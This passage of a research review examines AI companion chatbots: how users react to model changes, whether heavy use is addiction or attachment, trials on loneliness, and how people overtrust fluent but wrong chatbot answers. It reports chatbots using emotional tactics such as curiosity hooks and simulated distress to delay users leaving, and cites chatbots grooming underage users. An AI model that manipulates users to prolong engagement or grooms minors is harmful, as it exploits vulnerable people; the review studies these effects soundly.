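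The hint worked because it made people curious, and much of the answering back after the other replies came from anger. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. In a sample of those who wrote again, 75% repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite. A further experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. These tactics can therefore briefly delay people from leaving without those people being attached to the chatbot or dependent on it.

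De Freitas later proposed that simulated distress works by drawing on people's urge to give care. On this account, an attached user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help. The farewell experiment offers little support for this, because the reply in which the chatbot most directly asked for care was the least effective, and guilt did not explain the replies' effects.

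But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt may require a longer relationship. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will have more effect on people who are already attached. An experiment with long-term users could test this.

### When a companion changes or disappears

Outages and updates show how people react when they lose a companion they chose. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering.

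*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which De Freitas and others compared 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after updates to Replika and ChatGPT. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Of the posts that expressed this loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

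*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of this research, found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best friend. Asked to imagine losing various things, they expected to mourn the companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. They did not expect its loss to be especially disappointing, which suggests that their reaction to the update was grief rather than the disappointment behind most complaints about software updates. ChatGPT users, by contrast, felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people in their lives, so the strong reactions to GPT-4o's removal probably came from a minority.

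In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) identified 30 occasions on which a company altered, restricted or closed an AI companion, and analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments surrounding 19 of them. They used software to classify the language of each post, and used unrelated forums to help account for background trends. After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds for stress rose by about 6%. The estimated rise for suicidal expression was 12%, but the 95% interval ran from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

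Reactions were worse when users lost something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play. Users posted more about loneliness when the company gave no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations. Companies gave adequate warning in only 10 of the 30 cases and practical help in 8.

These figures describe the language used in Reddit communities, not diagnoses, and members of those communities are probably more attached than most users. Do and colleagues also mostly included only changes that users had visibly objected to, which makes the average reaction look stronger than it would across all updates.

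Users' attempts to save a companion also show what they valued in it. Do and colleagues cite a survey by Banks of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down with about a week's notice. Many described the loss as a death and tried to recreate the same companion on another platform. Do and colleagues also cite Lai's analysis of the #Keep4o campaign, which found that people opposed GPT-4o's removal partly because they needed it for tasks and partly because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) compares users' reported grief to the grief of losing a person, and points out that companies offer users no closure.

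### Addiction or attachment

Some researchers describe these reactions as addiction. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research that found addictive patterns of use affecting people's daily lives. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares the distress over Replika's change to withdrawal, but states that this is not a clinical diagnosis.

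Others think it is premature to call this dependence an addiction. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* notes that researchers have produced at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. It warns that psychologists have mistakenly treated everyday behaviours as illnesses before, and argues that calling something an addiction requires convincing evidence of harmful consequences and impaired control, among other things.

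Many studies of chatbot dependence start from an addiction framework, although *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) found no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found that scales of AI dependence were either borrowed from research on phones and social media or newly invented, and could confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer with a deadline might agree that she feels anxious when she can't use a chatbot because she needs it for her work.

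Kirk and colleagues' results don't fit the addiction model very well either. Larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, but the most relationship-seeking chatbots put people off. The researchers think a milder process is more likely, in which chatting takes time away from healthier activities.

De Freitas prefers attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their carers. Its four signs are staying close to someone, distress at separation, seeking comfort from them when upset, and gaining the confidence to do other things. De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions but considers the evidence for the last the most tentative. The first two are not very distinctive, since many people keep their phones close and hate to lose them. The attempts by Soulmate's users to rebuild particular companions are better evidence of attachment,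 because they wanted the same companion back, whereas a smoker who can't get one brand will usually accept another.

Attachment is also not necessarily harmful. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes distinguishing a meaningful bond, or ordinary grief at losing one, from a persistent inability to adapt. It hypothesizes that inflexibility about a particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress or disruption to daily life, even after accounting for general dependence on AI. This is still a proposal rather than an established syndrome.

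To show that people can become addicted to chatbots, researchers would need to follow people for months while they use chatbots as they please. They would need to find that some repeatedly try and fail to cut down, and continue even though their sleep, work or relationships are suffering. Clinical interviews and usage records would be needed to confirm this. Researchers would also need to show that the chatbot contributed to the damage, because people who are already struggling may use it more.

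Researchers would need a different test to show attachment. They could give distressed users either their usual companion chatbot or an equally capable one they had never used, and see whether only the familiar one calmed them. If any fluent chatbot would comfort Nora equally well, she may depend more on having someone to talk to at night than on this particular chatbot.

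## What AI companionship does to loneliness and human relationships

People who turn to chatbots for company tend to be lonelier than other people. This may be because lonely people seek out chatbots when they have few others to talk to (social compensation), or because chatbots make people lonelier by taking time and attention that would have gone to other people (social displacement). Both could be true of the same person. Someone might first open a chat because her aunt is asleep, then ring her aunt less often because she has the chatbot.

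Something else could also cause both loneliness and greater chatbot use. Moving to a new city, for example, may make someone lonelier and lead them to use a chatbot more, even if neither change affects the other.

### What each kind of study can decide

A one-time survey can show that loneliness and chatbot use go together, but not which came first. A study that questions the same people several times can show whether chatbot use tends to rise before or after loneliness does. It still can't rule out that something else caused both, such as a divorce that leads someone to start using a chatbot in March and leaves them lonely by June.

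In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a chatbot, so a difference between the groups must come from the chatbot or from luck. But a trial tests only the amount of use it assigns, usually five or ten minutes a day for a few weeks, and only against whatever the other group was doing. Comparing heavy and light users within a trial loses the benefit of randomisation, because the participants chose for themselves how much extra to chat.

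### The trials

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the largest trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or no set topic). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

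Phang and colleagues reported that people assigned a voice chatbot ended up less lonely than people assigned a text one, after adjusting for time spent using it. That adjustment can bias the comparison because the assigned version can affect how long people chat. If an engaging voice draws lonely people into long sessions, voice and text users with equal hours will be different kinds of people. A revised version of the trial report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

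In the trial's best-known finding, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. By the end, the heaviest users were socialising less and reported more dependence and problematic use. This is therefore only a correlation, and both rival explanations predict it.

On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks, but they also socialised less. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether either change would have happened without one. De Freitas points out the same weakness.

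In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (satisfaction with one's social life and sense of belonging), or in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships. A trial of this size can reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

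The groups did differ in how much they wanted company and support. The Replika users scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end. Chatting may have made them want more human contact, or reminded them that they lacked it.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more human-like reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They suggest this may be cause for concern. But these people also described Replika's effects as more helpful, and they scored no differently on the separate social health scale than people who found it less human-like. People who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported that the games had more impact, so some participants may just give high ratings to everything.

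A third trial tested whether a chatbot can substitute for a person. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Gizmodo's *Lonely people are better off texting strangers than messaging a chatbot* reports that students in the first two groups exchanged an average of about eight to ten messages.

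Only the students who texted a person reported lower loneliness afterwards. Sam did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it than after journalling. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to express empathy back to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can give support as well as receive it, but the trial did not test that explanation directly.

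De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Unlike Sam, a fellow first-year student is also a potential friend who knows other potential friends. These differences make it harder to isolate what is special about human conversation, but the comparison is still realistic because human contact normally comes with such advantages. It is less realistic for people with no obvious peer to text. The senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, notes that an AI companion might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults.

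None of these trials shows that modest daily chatbot use makes people lonelier. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of relationship-seeking models likewise found no effect on well-being. The trials also give little reason to expect a lasting cure for loneliness from chatbot use assigned by researchers.

### Relief and other benefits

The evidence for short-term relief is much better. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people rated their loneliness before and after talking to a chatbot each day for a week. They were less lonely afterward, and the improvement was larger than people had predicted, though it shrank as the week went on.

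In other experiments from the same work, the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube, according to De Freitas, a co-author. The benefit lasted through a week of daily use but did not grow from one session to the next. Feeling heard seemed to explain the relief better than how well the chatbot conversed.

This is compatible with the disappointing results of the longer trials. The longer questionnaires are meant to measure a general shortage of close relationships, which is different from loneliness at a particular moment. A conversation at midnight can make Nora feel less alone until she falls asleep, and that has some value even if she is just as isolated the following month.

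*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) found a similar split among 467 people who used chatbots socially. The study sorted users into five groups, from people who treated the AI mainly as a tool to people with an intimate bond. Users with deeper bonds felt much more cared for and connected in their relationship with the AI, but the groups differed only slightly in general loneliness. Deep companionship did not require users to believe the AI had a mind. The data came from a single survey, so they can't show whether the bond changed anyone's loneliness.

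Chatbots also let people disclose things they would not tell anyone else. In a survey of Character.AI users, those with few confidants disclosed more to chatbots, so this may matter most to them. In another survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Their accounts can't establish what would have happened without the app, but the benefit would be important even if only some of them were right.

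Products designed to improve well-being may do better than ordinary companions. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion reported less loneliness, better well-being and a stronger connection to their university than students without it. The comparison group had no substitute activity, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention participants received or from expecting to feel better. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites a structured mental health programme that reduced anxiety and particularly benefited users who were lonelier or had less social support. If that holds up, some of the people who seem most at risk from chatbots could also gain the most from well-designed ones.

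### Following people for a year

The longest studies mostly observe people who choose how to use chatbots. This makes the studies more realistic than the trials but harder to interpret.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The results depended on how loneliness was measured. People who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected tended to increase their chatbot use later, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

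The first result supports displacement and the second supports compensation. Both processes could be at work, with chatbot use making people feel more isolated without changing their wider social lives. But a single question is a noisy measure, and a link that doesn't also appear on a more stable measure is fairly weak evidence. The analyses were also exploratory, and Folk and Dunn urge caution. The Star's news article *Lonely?* (2026) was less careful, describing the answer to whether talking to an AI chatbot makes people less lonely as "a pretty clear no".

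In *Living with AI Companions*, published in September 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked for displacement more directly. They surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed. All three tended to persist, and people who started as intensive users later used chatbots more for companionship, even after accounting for their initial companionship use.

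People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. According to the abstract, lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbots and well-being, but the reported numbers don't support "mainly". For intensity of use, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact has a coefficient of −0.02 and the remainder has one of −0.06, so lower contact accounts for less than a third of the total. The remainder was not statistically significant, which may be why it is discounted in the abstract, but it could still differ from zero.

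These effects are small. A coefficient of −0.02 means that for someone one standard deviation above average in intensity, expected well-being is only a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower by this route. How heavily people used chatbots at the first survey also did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

A more serious problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use that supposedly reduced it. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to Character.AI would produce the same pattern. So although the study followed people for a year, its evidence for displacement is closer to that of a single survey. Many participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and the researchers corrected only for differences they could observe.

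One experiment also provides a little evidence about longer-term effects. In 2024, Chandra and colleagues assigned 89 people to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. Suh and colleagues followed up with 114 of them a year later. The people assigned to chat were somewhat lonelier than the others (p = 0.024), but this was one of several comparisons, and no difference between the groups remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five weeks of chatting apparently had no large lasting effect on most people.

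### Which users do worse

Why people use chatbots seems to matter more than whether they use them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the Character.AI researchers, surveyed 1,131 US adults. People who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall, but those who used them mainly for companionship had lower well-being. It was lower still among companionship users who chatted intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves.

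People with smaller social circles were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, as the compensation theory predicts. But chatbots did not appear to make up for the lack of human company, since a small social circle was associated with low well-being whether or not someone used chatbots for companionship.

Companionship was also more common than people's stated reasons suggest. Only 11.8% chose it as their main reason for using a chatbot, but 51.0% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some of that was role-play, which may not involve real attachment.

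Suh and colleagues studied problematic use of AI, meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with the rest of life. People who had stronger motives for using AI, whether for social contact, escape, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use a year later. What they used AI for seemed to explain this link better than how often they used it. Turning to AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, compared with 22% for frequency.

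The 77% is probably too high because the same survey measured both emotional use and problematic use, and the two measures overlap. The problematic-use scale partly measures turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is very close to using it to manage feelings. Problematic use was also rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint.

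Loneliness before the experiment barely correlated with problematic use more than a year later (0.03), although people with more problematic use were lonelier at the final survey (0.29). This is weak evidence against the idea that lonely people are more likely to develop problematic use. Suh and colleagues consider their results on personal characteristics inconclusive because the study had so few participants.

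The table compares the main candidates for a warning sign across studies.

| Possible warning sign | Evidence that these users do worse | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy use | Worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial (Fang and colleagues) and slightly lower well-being at the one-year follow-up (Zhang and colleagues) | Higher well-being in the earlier Character.AI survey (Zhang and colleagues) |
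| Seeking companionship or emotional support | Lower well-being in both Character.AI studies, and more problematic use (Suh and colleagues) | No significant effect of assigning people personal topics (Fang and colleagues) |
| Loneliness at the start | Worse outcomes after four weeks (Phang and colleagues) | No clear link with problematic use a year later (Suh and colleagues) |
| Trusting, liking or humanising the chatbot | More dependence and problematic use (Fang and colleagues) | More helpful effects reported, and no difference in social health (Guingrich and Graziano) |

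Seeking companionship or emotional support is the most consistent of these, though the two Character.AI studies come from the same team and probably share participants. It may be more a sign of trouble than a cause. Assigning people to discuss personal topics had no measurable effect, whereas people who seek such conversations on their own often have a reason to. Five assigned minutes may also be too different from confiding in a chatbot every night for the comparison to tell us much.

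Averages could hide serious effects that are concentrated in a small group. Phang and colleagues used software to detect emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of these users rarely or never had emotional conversations, but for a few, more than half of their conversations were emotional. Over time, emotional content stayed flat or declined for most users and increased for a minority.

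*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) proposes a reason for such different outcomes. Based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, it argues that the same system intensifies the user's existing emotional state, for better or worse. This would fit much of the mixed evidence, but also almost any other mix of results. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's emotional state first, predict who will gain and who will suffer, and then check those predictions.

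### Adolescents

Almost none of this evidence is about adolescents. The trials and year-long studies described above recruited adults. The comparison of Sam with a fellow student came closest, since its participants had just started university. Suh and colleagues' follow-up included only three people aged 18 to 25.

Most of the existing evidence is about how people use AI companions. De Freitas cites a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in spring 2025 by Common Sense Media, a children and technology organisation. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen an AI companion over a person for a conversation about something important or serious, and 31% found such conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends.

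The survey also found that 18% used companions to practise social interaction and 12% for emotional or mental health support. A shy teenager who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a friend has probably benefited, but one who keeps rehearsing and never has it may be worse off. The survey did not track the teenagers' friendships over time, so it doesn't show which outcome is more common.

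Adolescents may react differently from adults. De Freitas suggests that they may be especially vulnerable to companions that appear to need them, because their sensitivity to social signals develops faster than their impulse control. They are also still learning how to disagree with friends and make up afterwards, and a companion that never takes offence gives them little practice. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a measurement of harm.

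Individual cases give more direct grounds for concern. Zhang and colleagues cite documented incidents in which chatbots on character-based platforms groomed underage users. Such cases justify precautions without waiting for experimental evidence, but they can't show how common serious harm is or how ordinary use affects the average teenager. Finding that out would take studies that follow teenagers for a year or more and measure their friendships before, during and after they use chatbots.

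## How people come to trust a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants

In her angry email, Nora repeated the chatbot's false claim about the law without checking it. Whether it was reasonable to believe the chatbot depends on how often it is right and how well she can tell when it is wrong.

### Calibrated reliance

Reliance is calibrated when a person trusts a system's answers about as much as its accuracy justifies. Two rates show how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, the share of wrong answers they accept and the share of right answers they reject. Both are needed because anyone can get the first to zero by rejecting every answer, or the second by accepting every answer.

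Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions for Nora and gets 85 right. If she accepts every answer, she scores 85. Suppose instead that she rejects 9 of the 15 wrong answers, along with 5 of the right ones, and works out those 14 questions herself. If she gets 8 of them right, she scores 88.

| | Accepts everything | Is selective |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 15 of 15 (100%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
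| Right answers rejected | 0 of 85 (0%) | 5 of 85 (6%) |
| Final score | 85 | 88 |

Being selective helped because the answers Nora doubted were wrong more often than the rest. She gave up 5 correct answers and gained 8. If she had rejected 14 answers at random, about 12 of them would have been correct, and she would have lost about four points.

Higher scores with a chatbot do not show that people can tell when it is wrong, so a study that finds them does not rule out overtrust. If Nora would have scored 60 on her own, accepting all of the chatbot's answers raises her score by 25 points even though she catches no errors. When she is selective, she still accepts 40% of the wrong answers.

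Accepting every answer is not always overtrust either. It would be sensible if Nora knew that the chatbot was right 85% of the time and could not do better herself on any particular question. It becomes overtrust if she thinks the chatbot is more accurate than it is, or ignores good reasons to doubt a particular answer.

### What makes a wrong answer convincing

A clear, confident answer from a person is some evidence that they know the subject, because most people struggle to explain what they don't understand. Freire and colleagues note that Descartes considered the ability to use words appropriately in any situation the only reliable outward sign of thought. Fluency is much weaker evidence of knowledge in a language model, because the model can write a false answer as smoothly as a true one.

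Long explanations can mislead in a similar way. A chatbot that gives Nora three paragraphs on property and consent seems to have done some research. She could check each step, but people may be reassured by an explanation without examining it. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) cites research in which explaining a system's decisions increased trust even when the explanation was nonsense. It also cites an experiment in which simulated typing made a system seem more competent and trustworthy without improving it. Language models do produce their replies piece by piece, so text that appears gradually is not always a simulation, but it can still look like careful thought.

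Past success also builds trust, including on tasks where the chatbot is less reliable. If it has explained Nora's bank statements correctly for months, she may expect it to be just as good on property law. Freire and colleagues point out that accuracy can decline during a long conversation, when a user may be most comfortable relying on the chatbot. People often stop using an algorithm after they see it make a mistake, but they have to notice the mistake first. If the chatbot gets the law wrong and nobody corrects it, Nora will remember the answer as another success.

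Checking takes effort, too. The chatbot answers in seconds, while finding the relevant law or asking a lawyer could take Nora an afternoon. When a chatbot is fairly accurate, most checks only confirm its answer, so checking starts to feel like a waste of time.

Long before modern chatbots, psychologists studied a similar problem called "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of staying alert. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, trace the idea to Mosier and Skitka (1996) and mention its two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as Nora did about the law, and errors of omission when they miss something because the aid did not point it out. Nora may be making an error of omission when she forgets the two messages she ignored, because the chatbot never brings them up.

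### Following faulty advice

In three experiments, with 1,372 participants in the combined analysis, Shaw and Nave tested how people respond to right and wrong advice. They used seven puzzles from a test in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

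Participants could consult a version of GPT-4o as much as they liked while solving the puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles people solved in two of the experiments. The last two columns include people who had the chatbot available but did not consult it.

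| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In each case, people did worse when they had access to faulty advice than when they had no chatbot. But only about half the advice was faulty, so people in the first experiment still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 45.8% without the chatbot, even though they rarely caught its mistakes.

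Access to the chatbot also increased confidence. In the first experiment, people rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, and those who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every puzzle, average confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot and 77.5 without it, and did not differ significantly depending on whether the chatbot's advice was right or wrong. People were still somewhat more likely to be right when they felt surer.

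Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately give a system part of a task but keep thinking about the result. When people consulted a faulty chatbot in the three experiments, Shaw and Nave classified 73.2% of the cases as surrender.

That figure probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway, since people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The researchers also inferred surrender from the final answer, so someone who thought hard and found the chatbot's explanation convincing would count as having surrendered. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the faulty advice changed people's answers.

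The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The deadline made them less accurate, but participants followed wrong advice about as often with the deadline (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). If people follow a chatbot mainly to save effort, a deadline should make them follow it more. The combined analysis showed more surrender under time pressure, but the evidence was fairly weak (p = 0.044).

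Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group. But rewards and feedback improved unaided performance even more, so faulty advice still left these people nearly 19 percentage points below their score without a chatbot. Shaw and Nave combined the reward with the feedback, so it is unclear which helped, and Nora would rarely get either outside a laboratory.

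People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments are "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of everyday use. The puzzles are unusual because they bring a tempting wrong answer to mind for nearly everyone, whereas people have no answer in mind for many everyday questions.

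### The confidence gap

In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

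In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. When no money was at stake, people declined 35% of the questions without advice and 1% with it. So advice can make people less likely to decline a question even when they haven't asked for it.

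The third of the five experiments also measured confidence. Half of the participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Average confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 29.6 | 28% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 75.9 | 10% |
| No AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% |
| AI available, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% |

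Without AI, average confidence was close to actual accuracy. With AI and no money at stake, confidence was about 66 points too high. The abstract's statement that confidence "nearly doubled" is true only for cases where money was at stake. With no money at stake, confidence rose to more than two and a half times its original level.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how much people feel they need to know before answering. Based on the confidence ratings, a simpler explanation is that their standard for answering may have stayed the same while the chatbot made them think they had met it. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI thought their chance was about 74%, so if they believed that, they had good reason to answer.

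The researchers also argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know it was usually wrong, and someone who had found chatbots reliable on other film questions could reasonably expect them to know these details too. The experiments show that people do worse when they trust bad advice, but not that trusting it was unreasonable given what they knew.

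*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence that an AI expressed. People who had worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after they stopped working with it, and immediate feedback only partly reduced the effect. The article also cites research by Klingbeil and colleagues in which some people relied too much on advice merely because they knew it came from an AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had or with their own interests.

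Copying a chatbot's confidence would help people if it sounded sure only when it was likely to be right, but it can mislead them when the chatbot sounds equally sure about everything. Researchers have tested whether developers can fix this by adding labels that show when an answer is uncertain.

### How often chatbots guess

A chatbot can spare its users from having to catch an error by saying that it does not know. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models do this with questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate", defined in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is:

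hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Current models differ widely on this measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, both at their highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. A model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it guesses. Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' overall index in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). Astra overtook it in November to rank second, behind Anthropic's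 Claude Fable 5.2. Astra was also second to Fable 5.2 on factual accuracy.

A model that often guesses when it doesn't know the answer can still be right most of the time. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, and has a net score of 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. A model with the same knowledge but a 4% hallucination rate would answer fewer than 1% wrongly.

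A model can have a low hallucination rate and still answer few questions correctly, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

The best models have improved a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The highest net score soon afterwards was 13 (The Decoder, *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*), and it is now 67. That rise probably understates the progress, because Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The test focuses on knowledge stored in the model, so a chatbot that searches the web may make fewer mistakes.

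### Whether deference becomes reasonable

As chatbots improve, deferring to them makes more sense. Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational" when the system performs better than the person. By that standard, deference that looks like overtrust in an experiment with deliberately faulty advice could be a good habit in ordinary life.

Nora's 100 questions show how strong this argument is. If the chatbot improves but Nora's judgement does not, she still rejects 60% of its wrong answers and about 6% of its right ones. When she rejects an answer, she still gets the question right on her own 8 times out of 14.

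| Chatbot's right answers | Wrong answers Nora accepts | Share of her rejections that are justified | Her score compared with accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 6 | 64% | +3.0 |
| 95 | 2 | 35% | −0.7 |
| 99 | 0.4 | 9% | −2.2 |

Most of her doubts about the weakest chatbot are justified, but about nine in ten of her doubts about the best one are false alarms. She would score higher by accepting all of the best chatbot's answers than by relying on her own, although she would miss its one remaining error. Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer, because an answer that looks suspicious is more likely to be right.

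The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on three stronger models, including GPT-5.5. All three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone who had already received several correct answers would have little reason to doubt the next one.

Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of doctors performing endoscopies, which suggested that regular use of AI may weaken their ability to make diagnoses without it. If people lose skills this way, they will be less able to spot the few errors the AI still makes.

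The table treats every error as equally costly, but in practice some matter much more than others. Checking an answer is worthwhile when:

chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and reveals 90% of errors. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time, the check is worthwhile when an error would take up more than about an hour and a quarter of Nora's time. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about eighteen and a half hours. At that accuracy, it makes little sense to check a film fact, but wrongly accusing her sister of breaking the law could easily do more harm than losing eighteen and a half hours.

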